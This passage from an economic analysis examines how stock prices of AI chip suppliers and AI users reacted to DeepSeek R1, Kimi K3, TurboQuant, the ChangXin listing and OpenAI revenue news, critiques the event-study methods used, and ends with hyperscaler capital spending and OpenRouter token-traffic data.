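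Their abnormal returns from 21 to 28 January were 1.2 percentage points higher than those of the other companies, after controlling for industry, size, profitability and several other traits. The t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) is 2.63, and researchers usually treat values above about 2 as statistically significant. The correlation and averages that Zhao reports imply a gap of about 2.3 points before these controls, so differences in those traits account for roughly half of the raw gap.

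Zhao argues that an open-weight model helps such companies by lowering the cost of using AI and by letting them run the model on their own machines, without sending confidential data to a supplier. In line with this, the effect was stronger for companies with less access to finance and those with more secrets to protect, such as heavy spenders on research. Exposed companies were also more likely to talk about adopting DeepSeek or similar models afterwards, and to use DeepSeek in code they published. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies that already talked about AI would probably have talked about any prominent new model.

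The gap kept widening for about a month after the window. Zhao takes this as a sign that investors had not simply overreacted, and it does rule out a quick reversal. But if investors had finished reacting to R1 by 28 January, something else must have caused the further gains, and it may also have helped these shares during the window.

Zhao estimates gains of about $200 billion by multiplying 1.2% by the exposed companies' combined market value of $16.7 trillion. This is probably too high, because the 1.2% gives every company equal weight and the effect was stronger among small companies, while a few giants make up much of the $16.7 trillion. The 1.2% is also a gain relative to other companies, so the exposed companies may not have risen in value.

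Even a $200 billion gain for listed users would be smaller than the suppliers' losses. At Tuesday's close, Nvidia alone was still worth about $335 billion less than on Friday, and many other suppliers were down too. Some value may have moved from suppliers to listed users, but most of the loss was not offset by gains elsewhere in the stock market. Private companies and ordinary customers also benefit from cheaper AI, but share prices don't reflect those benefits.

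### The opposite pattern in China

Li's *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch* applied the market model to 152 Chinese companies: 38 suppliers of computing (such as makers of chips and servers), 99 companies that apply AI in fields such as education and healthcare, and 15 that do both. Li estimated each share's normal behaviour over 120 trading days, ending 20 days before DeepSeek-R1's release on 20 January.

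| Group and benchmark | Day 0 to day 10 | Day 0 to day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing suppliers, CSI 300 index | +15.1% | +28.7% |
| AI application companies, CSI 300 index | +4.9% | −1.4% |
| All 152 companies, CSI 300 index | +5.9% | +3.6% |
| All 152 companies, CSI 1000 index | +1.1% | −4.2% |

In China, suppliers gained most. Li attributes this to computing still being scarce relative to what AI users needed. Export controls may also have contributed, because they kept Nvidia's best chips out of the country and left Chinese suppliers with less competition. Investors could therefore expect both more spending on Chinese hardware and less on Nvidia's.

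The size of these gains is much less certain. Switching from the CSI 300 to the broader CSI 1000, which contains different companies, turns a gain for the whole sample into a loss after 20 days, although Li writes that the direction of the results doesn't change. The group averages are also hard to reconcile. For all 152 companies to average +3.6%, the 15 that do both kinds of business must have lost about 27% while the pure suppliers gained 29%, a gap that is hard to believe for companies in the same industries.

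Zhao's draft repeats its test on Chinese companies and finds that those with high exposure to generative AI gained even more than their US counterparts. This does not necessarily contradict Li's result for application companies. Many of those sell AI products, and a free model may help their competitors, whereas a manufacturer or bank that only uses AI faces less risk from it.

Between March and July 2025, Zhao also asked 925 listed Chinese companies about DeepSeek through the stock exchanges' question platforms. About 23% said they had already deployed it, and 32% said they planned to. These percentages may be too high, because companies answering shareholders in public have a reason to sound up to date. They still suggest that investors who expected wide adoption had some basis for doing so.

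### One event shared by every company

Event studies are most reliable when companies receive their news on different dates, as with merger announcements, because unrelated shocks then tend to cancel out in the average. DeepSeek's news reached every company at once, so anything else that moved AI shares that week also moved the average.

Li's tests count each company once for every day in the 11-day window, which turns 152 companies into 1,672 observations and gives a t-statistic of 15.2. But each company has only one cumulative return, and counting it once reduces the t-statistic to 4.6.

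That number still treats the companies as independent. If n companies' abnormal returns have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the true standard error of their average is larger by a factor of:

√(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 152 companies and a correlation of only 0.1 between their returns, the t-statistic shrinks by a factor of 4.0, from 4.6 to about 1.1, so a result that looked very strong would no longer be statistically significant.

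Zhao handles the problem better but doesn't fully solve it. Comparing companies within the same industry removes much of the movement their shares have in common. Zhao also ran the test on the six trading days before the release and found no significant difference. But one ordinary week can't show how often a gap of 1.2 points appears by chance, which would require repeating the test on several hundred past weeks.

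The news also moved the benchmarks behind Zhao's estimate, which could distort it. The main version uses the Fama–French three-factor model, which compares each share with the market, with small companies and with value shares, which are cheap relative to the company's accounting assets. On 27 January, the S&P 500's growth shares fell about 3.6% while its value shares rose nearly 1%, the widest one-day gap in favour of value in about 30 years of records, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI stock shock could spark broader gains in US market* (2025). The model's expected return for growth shares that day is therefore sharply negative, so a growth company whose share price held steady appears to have gained.

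Zhao also tried the simple market model, which leaves out the value benchmark, and still found a significant gain (t = 3.06). Nvidia's weight in the index matters little here. If Nvidia was 7% of the market and ended the window 10% lower, it lowered the index by 0.7%. For exposed companies with a β 0.3 higher than the others', that adds about 0.2 percentage points to a gap of 1.2.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, combine 29 releases of frontier models, including R1. They call a company exposed if its shares tend to do well in weeks when people's use of AI models grows quickly. Exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7% over five trading days around a release, or by 0.9% after adjustment for common patterns in share returns. The adjusted figure is significant only at the 10% level.

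This is the most reliable evidence that new models move the shares of AI-related companies, but it can't show whether value passed from suppliers to users. Borri and colleagues found high exposure among both retailers and chip makers, so the group that gained includes both suppliers and users. Most of the 29 releases also brought no surprise about costs. Companies whose shares followed the use of closed models earned an extra 0.52% a week, compared with 0.23% for those whose shares followed open-weight models, which fits poorly with Zhao's explanation.

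### Which day was the event?

Li, Alkhairi et al. and Borri et al. all date the event to 20 January, when DeepSeek released R1. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of a social network, uses 27 January because public attention peaked then. Taboga measures from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January, and does not adjust for the market or claim to isolate DeepSeek's effect.

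The choice of event window can reverse the result. A window that ends on 24 January shows Nvidia rising after R1's release, while one that covers only 27 January shows a record loss. Choosing the 27th because prices fell that day makes the test circular, since the worst day in any month will look abnormal. App downloads and internet searches are a more independent reason to choose that date, but not a fully independent one, because news of the crash also made people search for DeepSeek.

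Zhao's window covers most of these possibilities. It starts on the first US trading day after the release and ends on 28 January, when American searches for DeepSeek peaked. Companies that use AI also had a significant gain over a shorter window, from 24 to 28 January (t = 2.22).

Longer event windows also capture other news. Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Tesla were due to publish results that week, as Cyprus Mail's *US tech stock tumble highlights risk of market reliance on megacaps* (2025) noted. Alkhairi and colleagues' window includes those reports, while Zhao's closes before them. Donald Trump's inauguration is harder to exclude because it fell on 20 January, the day R1 was released. Zhao tested for one likely effect by sorting companies by whether their managers had talked about tariffs instead of AI, and found no difference in returns (t = 0.14). Tariff news is therefore unlikely to explain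 the gains of companies that use AI, though the test left out chip makers.

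## Later market falls compared

Studies of DeepSeek's release rest on one event, so they can't fully separate the effect of cheaper AI from whatever else moved shares that week. Chip shares fell sharply several more times in 2026, after different kinds of news. Google published a way to use less memory, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released a strong model at fairly ordinary prices, a Chinese memory maker raised money on the stock market, and OpenAI's revenue disappointed investors. If investors reason roughly as the theory suggests, each kind of news should hurt different companies.

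### An efficiency gain aimed at memory

On 24 March 2026 Google Research published TurboQuant, a method for compressing a language model's key-value cache. The cache stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that the model doesn't have to calculate them again. It grows with the length of each conversation and the number of users, and it takes up space in the memory beside the processor, which must also hold the model's parameters. According to Benzinga's *Memory Stocks Slide As Google's New AI Efficiency Breakthrough* (2026), TurboQuant shrinks the cache at least sixfold while keeping the model accurate.

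Memory shares fell on each of the next two days. Micron and Sandisk were each down more than 3% during trading on 25 March. On 26 March, SK Hynix fell about 6% in Seoul and Samsung 4.7%. Micron fell another 7.2% in US trading that day, Seagate 8.3% and Sandisk 10.1%, according to Oninvest's *Shares of memory makers in the U.S. and Asia fell*. Quartz reported that Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory, fell almost 6% that week.

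Compressing the cache sixfold reduces total memory use by much less. Suppose a model's parameters fill 60 of an accelerator's 100 gigabytes of memory and the cache fills the other 40. Compression cuts the cache to about 7 gigabytes, so the same work needs about 67, a third less than before. An operator can't take memory out of a chip it already owns, so it will probably use the free space for longer conversations or more users. The original 40 gigabytes could serve six times as many conversations if the processor can keep up. Memory sales then depend on how many more conversations people want once each one costs less.

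DeepSeek had already cut the same kind of cache by about 93% in its V3 and R1 models. Even so, Samsung's shares rose 200% in the year before TurboQuant, and Micron's and SK Hynix's rose more than 300%, according to Digital Today. Ben Barringer of the asset manager Quilter Cheviot said that Google's TurboQuant was a gradual development, and that firm prices and a shortage still supported the memory makers' earnings.

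TurboQuant also can't explain the whole slide, because Micron's shares began falling before Google published it. They fell for six consecutive sessions and lost more than 20%, according to Benzinga's *Micron Stock's Rally Looked Unstoppable* (2026). They lost about 10% in the two days after the announcement, so roughly half of the decline came earlier. Stocktwits' *MU Stock Selloff Intensifies After Google’s TurboQuant Rollout, Debt Buyback* (2026) linked part of the selling to Micron's decision to buy back some of its debt.

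Sandisk fell more than Micron, which is another reason to doubt that investors had worked out who would lose from a smaller cache. Sandisk and Kioxia make flash memory for storage, and Seagate makes hard disks. Some operators move older parts of a cache to flash, but most of it stays in the faster memory that Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix sell, so Sandisk should have fallen less. Digital Today's explanation that investors wanted a reason to take profits on shares that had risen several-fold fits the pattern better.

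### DeepSeek's second attempt

DeepSeek released V4, the successor to V3, on 24 April 2026. Markets reacted less to it than to DeepSeek's earlier model, according to *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026). V4 came close to the frontier, and by July it cost $0.87 per million output tokens, compared with $2.19 for R1 at its release.

That price is 60% lower than R1's, but 15 months had passed. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training efficiency triples each year, which would have cut the compute needed for a given result about fourfold in that time, while DeepSeek's price fell only 2.5-fold. V4 was also a better model than R1, so this comparison understates the progress, but investors who expected costs to keep falling had little reason to change their forecasts. TNW's *A Chinese open-source model just triggered another AI selloff* mentioned in July that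 DeepSeek had just cut its prices by 75%. If that cut covered V4, the model initially cost about $3.48, more than R1.

V4 could also run on Huawei's processors, a possible substitute for Nvidia's. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Gordon that a Chinese company could buy ten local chips for the price of one from Nvidia. In theory, an efficiency gain becomes a loss for a high-margin chip maker when customers can buy cheap substitutes. But US export controls had already kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Nvidia had few sales of them there to lose. Huawei's chips would have mattered far more to Nvidia's shareholders if Microsoft or Meta had been able to use them.

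### Kimi K3 and the return of the DeepSeek comparison

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on Thursday 16 July 2026. It was the largest open-weight model at the time, with 2.8 trillion parameters compared with R1's 671 billion. K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which tests models, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Gordon noted that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for another six months.

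Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared share prices after K3 with those after R1. The table gives the change in closing price between the first and last dates of each window, without adjustment for the market.

| | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| World semiconductor shares | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
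| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not listed | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount after K3 as after R1, but Nvidia lost about a quarter as much. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese laboratories that sell models much like Moonshot's, lost the most. Taboga concludes that investors saw R1 as a cheaper technology and K3 as an additional supplier at existing prices.

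K3's prices support this reading. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 used about twice as many tokens as the median model to complete the same tests, which reduced its price advantage. The full set of Artificial Analysis tests cost $2,437 to run on K3, $3,443 on Sol and $5,631 on Fable 5. K3 was therefore 29% cheaper to test than Sol, whereas R1's price had been about one twenty-seventh of o1's. Two slightly weaker models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, cost $640 and $712 to test. K3 was also the slowest of the six models that Taboga compares.

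Taboga also explains why shares in some Chinese companies with their own open models hardly fell. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi can earn money from AI through cloud services, phones and existing customers even if someone else has a better model. Zhipu had far fewer such sources of income. Its GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 overtook it.

The same reasoning applies to the large American companies. Their customers buy a service that combines the model with software tools, search, reliable data centres and a contract that makes someone liable for failures. Customers also spend time connecting the service to their own systems, which makes it harder to leave. Publishing a model's parameters gives competitors none of this. Taboga compares this to the spread of free software in the 1990s, which took profits from some software sellers but raised demand for the infrastructure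 and support around it. Even so, one start-up, Lindy, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek because the switch saved it several million dollars.

The argument is mostly reassuring for chip makers. Accelerators are part of the infrastructure that every model supplier needs, and Moonshot ran short of it within days and had to stop accepting new subscribers. But Taboga warns that infrastructure could come under pressure too if Chinese accelerator makers learn to produce competitive chips in large numbers.

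The contrast between the two episodes is less clear than it looks in the table. No specialised laboratory like Zhipu was on the stock market in January 2025, so nobody knows whether the shares of one would also have fallen by a third after R1. The large companies don't divide clearly into winners and losers either. Alphabet and Meta, which develop their own models, lost 6.5% and 5.2%, but Microsoft lost only 0.5% despite its stake in OpenAI. Futures contracts that let traders bet on the value of private companies fell 5.0% for OpenAI and 1.8% for Anthropic. Taboga gives these little weight because they trade on cryptocurrency exchanges where few people buy and sell.

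### Did K3 need less computing?

The day after the release, Ji and Pedone gave a different account in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. They wrote that the Nasdaq Composite fell 1.4% that Friday as investors considered a Chinese model that had achieved its results with less computing than American models. Gordon similarly thought K3 had shaken the belief that American companies could stay ahead by outspending their rivals on compute.

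This reading doesn't contradict K3's high price, because a laboratory with a model near the frontier can charge more than its costs. Moonshot's engineers had also used a form of attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones) that needs less memory for long texts. Steve Hou of the research company Silicon Data told MarketWatch that the model contained "genuine algorithmic innovations".

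R1 came with numbers investors could put into a forecast, such as the 2.788 million GPU-hours used to train V3. Taboga points out that K3's release included no comparable claim. Investors who believed K3 had needed less computing than its rivals couldn't tell whether the saving was 20% or 90%, which have very different consequences for chip sales.

There was also a case that K3 would increase demand for chips. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told MarketWatch that running it well takes Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 systems, which cost $4–6 million a rack. At one byte per parameter, K3 needs 2,800 gigabytes, the memory of 35 H100s, compared with nine for R1. A company that switches from a closed model to K3 therefore still has to buy or rent a lot of hardware, and it will use more of it per task if K3 keeps writing twice as many tokens. Ji and Pedone also cited Morgan Stanley's estimate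 that the largest technology companies could spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, so the bank evidently didn't expect cheaper models to reduce investment.

K3 more directly threatened the income that pays for the chips. Hou expected open models to put "pricing pressure on the frontier labs". Torsten Sloek of the investment firm Apollo, quoted by TNW, feared that Chinese and open models would push down AI revenue before the hyperscalers had earned back their spending. In the earlier model of a laboratory's choices, this lowers a, the value the laboratory gets from a better model. Chip orders would eventually fall in proportion, even if no model needed less computing. On this view, a new model supplier is bad news for chip makers too, but its effect is slower and less certain than that of a tenfold saving in training.

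### How much of the July fall belongs to K3

Taboga lists three other factors that could have deepened or masked the reaction to K3: company results, a wider fall in chip shares, and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The table therefore doesn't give even an upper limit on K3's effect. TNW adds fears about inflation and interest rates, and also cites Netflix, which fell about 9% on disappointing results, and TSMC. According to Gordon, TSMC's shares dropped 7% that Friday although its quarterly operating profit had risen 77%. South Korea's main index, the Kospi, lost more than 6% and Japan's Nikkei more than 4%.

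The market model from the event studies leaves little of Nvidia's fall to attribute to K3. If Nvidia moves twice as much as the S&P 500, as assumed before, a 1.5% fall in the index predicts a 3.0% fall in Nvidia's shares. The abnormal return is then −1.6%, compared with −14.0% in January 2025. The K3 window covers two trading days. If Nvidia's ordinary abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2.5% a day, the standard deviation over two days is about 3.5%. A loss of 1.6% is less than half of that, so it would have been unremarkable in a week without K3.

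The Chinese laboratory Zhipu lost a third of its value while Xiaomi's shares rose, which a war or a rise in interest rates wouldn't explain. K3 almost certainly caused most of Zhipu's fall, so that fall is the best evidence in the comparison that investors saw a new competitor. The evidence is weak both for and against the idea that they revised their forecasts of chip demand.

### ChangXin and the fear of new supply

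Memory makers were in much worse trouble twelve days after K3's release. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese maker of DRAM computer memory, began trading in Shanghai on Monday 27 July. *‘A lot of panic around the AI investment’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that CXMT had raised $8.6 billion and that its shares rose 466% in their debut. On Tuesday the Kospi closed nearly 11% lower, and the Philadelphia semiconductor index fell as much as 6% during the day.

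SK Hynix reported on Wednesday that its quarterly profit had risen sixfold, and its shares then dropped 19%. By that point the Kospi had lost 34% in 25 trading days, and Sandisk's shares were down 36%, according to Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks*. Memory makers had fallen much further than chip makers as a whole, with the Philadelphia index only 4.5% below its early June level.

An increase in supply can also do this to companies that earn scarcity rent. In the earlier model of a shortage, the price is proportional to S^(−1/e), where S is the quantity supplied and e is the elasticity of demand. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and a chip costs 25 to make and sells for 100. If a newcomer adds 10% to the world's supply, the price falls to about 83. The established makers' profit per chip then falls from 75 to 58, so they lose 23% of their profit even if they sell as many chips as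 before. A high current profit does not protect them, because it only reflects how severe the shortage is today.

Analysts whom Roytburg interviewed doubted that CXMT could have this effect soon. Matt Bryson of Wedbush said that CXMT's chips went mainly into Chinese PCs and phones, and that foreign competitors might sue it for patent infringement if it tried to sell more widely. CXMT also lacked the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which use extreme ultraviolet light and are made only by ASML. Chip makers can produce advanced memory with older machines, but doing so takes more steps and more money. A report that a Chinese company had begun mass-producing these older machines also alarmed investors that week. Bryson thought the development changed little, since Chinese memory makers could already buy such machines abroad.

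Memory was still scarce, its contract prices were rising, and analysts generally expected no significant new supply until 2028. These were good reasons to expect strong profits over the next two years, but those profits make up only a small part of the shares' value. Ohsung Kwon of Wells Fargo put chip shares at nearly 19 times the coming year's expected earnings, so two years of profit at that level equal about 11% of the price. An investor who accepted the 2028 date could still sell if they expected new factories to end the shortage after that, and a company that has just raised $8.6 billion is better able to build them.

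Worry about the hyperscalers' spending was a strong alternative to the listing as an explanation for the fall. The week before, Alphabet had reported the largest quarterly profit in corporate history, but it had invested $44.9 billion in the quarter and generated $39.1 billion of cash from its business. It also raised its planned spending for the year to as much as $205 billion, compared with $91 billion in 2025, and its shares fell. The rating agency Moody's expected the six largest hyperscalers to spend about $785 billion in 2026, with an "unclear" return.

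Kwon suggested a way to tell the explanations apart. If investors doubt that AI spending will pay off, chip makers and hyperscalers should fall together, because both depend on the same final customers. If investors disagree about which group will keep the profit, the two should move in opposite directions, because chip makers' income from high prices is a cost to hyperscalers. In July the correlation between the two groups was −0.31, the lowest on record, which fits a market in which buyers pay suppliers a scarcity rent. But Kwon expected the pattern to end, and Alphabet's fall during the same slide suggests that investors were already doubting that AI spending would pay off.

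Memory shares had also risen so far that small doubts could produce large losses. Sandisk was still up nearly 300% for the year after losing 36%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, called the panic "indiscriminate". CXMT probably contributed, because memory shares fell so much more than other chip shares. But the share prices don't show how much of the loss came from expected Chinese supply and how much from investors leaving a crowded trade.

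### A correction to OpenAI's revenue

The autumn falls began on Thursday 8 October, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, a customer of the chip makers, had annualised revenue (current sales projected over a full year) of $50 billion. Earlier reports had put it at close to $70 billion. Nvidia closed 2.9% lower, AMD 3.9% and Micron 4.8%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 345 Points as OpenAI Revenue Woes Weigh on Tech Stocks*.

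*美股半导体、光通信板块集体下跌，OpenAI营收不及预期* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that Nvidia lost about $168 billion of market value. A loss of that size would have been among its worst in 2024, but the company was by then worth about $5.8 trillion, so the fall was about 3%, which was ordinary for a bad day.

*OpenAI年化收入低于此前报道约180亿美元* (罗, 2026), in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, attributes much of the apparent shortfall in OpenAI's revenue to sales by its partners, which the earlier, higher figure had included. Demand for chips depends on what final customers spend on AI, and a customer who buys OpenAI's models through a partner still pays for computing. OpenAI also told investors that its annualised revenue had grown 77% in the third quarter. The correction did matter for companies that relied on OpenAI itself to pay its bills. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave,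 which rent data centres to AI companies, fell nearly 6% and nearly 8% respectively.

Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as oil price surges* (2026) names another cause. US crude oil rose 3.6% that day on fears of an American attack on Iran. Energy shares gained 2.9% while technology shares lost 1.8%, which could reflect either piece of news.

The slide continued into the following week, when investors turned their attention to debt. On 16 October CoreWeave fell 12%, taking its five-session loss to about 25%, and the yield on its bonds rose above 15%. The Philadelphia semiconductor index was on course for its eighth consecutive daily fall, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street tumbles as worries about AI trade and high oil prices* (2026). Counting back eight sessions puts the first fall on 7 October, before the report on OpenAI.

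When borrowing becomes more expensive, a chip maker's customers pay more, as they would after a price rise, but the extra money goes to the lender. Suppose a data-centre company borrows 100 to buy accelerators and repays it in equal instalments over five years. At 8% interest it pays 25.0 a year, and at 15% it pays 29.8, or 19% more. To keep the customer's yearly cost unchanged, the chip maker would have to cut its price by 16%. Nvidia's richest customers can pay from their own profits, but CoreWeave and similar companies can't. A jump in their borrowing costs can reduce chip orders even if AI use is still growing.

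### Nvidia's fall on 4 December 2026

Nvidia closed 7.81% lower on Friday 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The S&P 500 lost 1.47% and the Nasdaq Composite 2.37%. The day was calm outside technology, and more S&P 500 stocks were rising than falling in the last hour of trading, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

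Bad news about OpenAI and Nvidia had arrived within a day. Late on Thursday the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion through November, nearly 20% below its internal target. Then the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. Nvidia had held its earnings call more than two weeks earlier, and firms usually file straight after the call, according to *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026). Senators had also questioned Jensen Huang on Thursday about Nvidia chips that ended up in China.

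Nvidia fell about as much as rivals whose accounts were not in doubt. AMD and Broadcom each lost about 8%, Intel lost 7%, CoreWeave fell 12% and Oracle fell more than 9%. The late filing concerned only Nvidia, and might even help AMD and Broadcom if customers came to see Nvidia as a less reliable supplier. The OpenAI news, which the companies had in common, therefore probably caused most of the losses. SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% in Tokyo, and Associated Press connects the reversal to the Journal's report.

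After the market closed, Nvidia confirmed the filing delay and disclosed a material weakness in its financial controls, a flaw serious enough to let a large error into its accounts. It said the flaw had not caused any errors in past accounts. The shares fell about another 3% in after-hours trading, according to *清晨，集体大跳水，英伟达突发公告* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (证券时报). The weakness was new information, so this fall does not measure how far the delay alone had pushed the shares down earlier in the day. It does show that investors cared about Nvidia's accounts as well as its customers.

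News of this kind can lower a share price without changing anyone's forecast of chip sales. Under the earlier valuation formula, a share priced at 20 times next year's profit loses about 7% of its value if the return investors require rises by 0.4 of a percentage point. Investors who trust a company's figures less may well require that much extra return.

OpenAI was about $12 billion short of its yearly revenue target of a little over $60 billion. Even if it had meant to spend all of that $12 billion on computing, the shortfall would equal only about 1.5% of the $785 billion that Moody's expected the hyperscalers to invest in 2026. For an 8% fall in chip shares to make sense, investors must have treated OpenAI as a sign of how much customers in general would pay for AI, or worried that it couldn't honour its commitments to Oracle and CoreWeave.

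Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading only weeks earlier, rose 4% that day, which complicates the broader reading. Customers may have been leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, in which case demand for chips would be roughly unchanged. Deutscher suggests that investors may instead have expected Anthropic to benefit from OpenAI's trouble raising money. OpenAI had cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. The Journal attributed the slowdown to weaker demand among businesses and consumers. OpenAI replied that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, which is consistent with the earlier figures but is little evidence about October and November.

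A weak jobs report came out the same morning. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reported that traders responded by betting on fewer interest-rate rises in 2027. Lower expected rates normally help fast-growing companies, so the jobs report probably did not cause the fall in chip shares and may have softened it.

### The episodes by type of news

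With the same market adjustment applied to each date, Nvidia's abnormal return was −14.0% after R1, −1.6% after K3, −2.0% on 8 October and −4.9% on 4 December. The largest response by far was to R1, when investors heard that a leading model needed fewer chips. But R1 was also the first shock of its kind and came from a company few investors knew, so novelty could explain part of the difference.

The sample is also biased toward large falls. Journalists write about a new method or model when shares fall, and nobody connects most efficiency gains to the market. DeepSeek V4 is the only episode included here for a reason other than a large fall. The market's milder reaction to it suggests that a longer list of technical advances would show a weaker link between cheaper AI and chip shares.

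| Type of news | Episode | Falls in share prices | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper technology | DeepSeek R1, 27 January 2025 | Nvidia −17.0%, electricity and cooling suppliers −21% to −30% | Tariff rumours, possible export controls |
| Cheaper technology | TurboQuant, 25–26 March 2026 | Sandisk about −13%, Micron about −10%, SK Hynix about −6% | Slide already under way, profit-taking |
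| Cheaper technology | DeepSeek V4, 24 April 2026 | Milder reaction than to DeepSeek's earlier model | Investors already knew DeepSeek |
| New model supplier | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 | Zhipu −35.1%, MiniMax −17.1%, Nvidia −4.6% | Company results, Iran war, wider fall in chip shares |
| New memory supplier | ChangXin listing, 27–29 July 2026 | SK Hynix −19% on 29 July, Kospi nearly −11% on 28 July | Doubts about hyperscaler spending, very large earlier gains |
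| Weaker buyers | OpenAI revenue correction, 8 October 2026 | CoreWeave nearly −8%, Oracle nearly −6%, Nvidia −2.9% | Oil prices, Iran |
| Weaker buyers | Worries about AI companies' debt, 16 October 2026 | CoreWeave −12%, Broadcom −3.6% | Oil prices, interest rates |
| Weaker buyers | OpenAI below target, 4 December 2026 | CoreWeave −12%, Oracle more than −9%, Nvidia −7.81% | Nvidia's late filing, Senate hearing |

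## Demand for computing after the cost cut

Despite the investor fears reflected in share prices, customers bought far more computing after January 2025 than even the most optimistic analysts had forecast. It is much less certain that they did so because AI had become cheaper.

### Capital spending and Nvidia's sales

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That was 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) cites planned spending of about $325 billion in 2025 by the four largest US cloud providers. They almost certainly spent more, because Fitzgerald's growth rates imply about $114 billion for the third quarter of 2025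 alone, and the other three quarters would have had to average only $70 billion to keep to the plan.

The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 total. The table shows each company's latest spending plan and how much it has increased since January.

| Company | October plan for 2026 | Increase since January |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $20 billion |
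| Google | $195–205 billion | $20 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | about $30 billion (January figure estimated) |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $10–20 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion | about $80–90 billion |

Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, so the cut isn't a sign of weaker demand. These budgets also pay for land, buildings, power equipment and the companies' own chips, so they are an imperfect guide to Nvidia's orders.

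Nvidia's revenue is a more direct measure of demand. It was $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 and $82 billion in the same quarter a year later, according to Taboga. Nvidia has since reported two quarters with higher revenue.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44 billion |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion |
| April 2026 | $82 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion |
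| October 2026 | $115.8 billion |
| January 2027 (company outlook) | about $130 billion |

Under the outlook reported in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), Nvidia's revenue per week would rise about 4%, from $8.9 billion in the October quarter to $9.3 billion in the next. It rose 20% in the October quarter. Total quarterly revenue would grow 12%, partly because the new quarter has an extra week, as secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) points out.

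Even so, Nvidia has far exceeded what analysts expected before the DeepSeek sell-off. In mid-January 2025 the consensus forecast for its data-centre revenue in fiscal 2027 was nearly $224 billion, and the most optimistic analysts thought it might reach about $324 billion. If Nvidia meets its outlook, total revenue for the year will be about $424 billion. Data-centre revenue would be roughly $390 billion of that if it keeps the 93% share it had in the October quarter.

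### Tokens on OpenRouter

Revenue doesn't measure how much people use AI. The most detailed public record of use comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models. Taboga estimates its weekly traffic in tokens and compares the total with traffic to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models of the four US laboratories | Their share |
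|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

Total use grew 109-fold in eighteen months. By October 2026 it had reached 164 trillion tokens a week, according to Zhang and colleagues. Traffic to the four laboratories' closed models rose 39-fold, but these models still lost most of their share.

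The four laboratories had almost the same share a year after R1's release as in the week it came out, then lost most of it in the following six months. This timing makes it harder to credit R1 with the shift to other models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that open models rose from about 25% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025 to 45% in August, but fell back to 25% by December.

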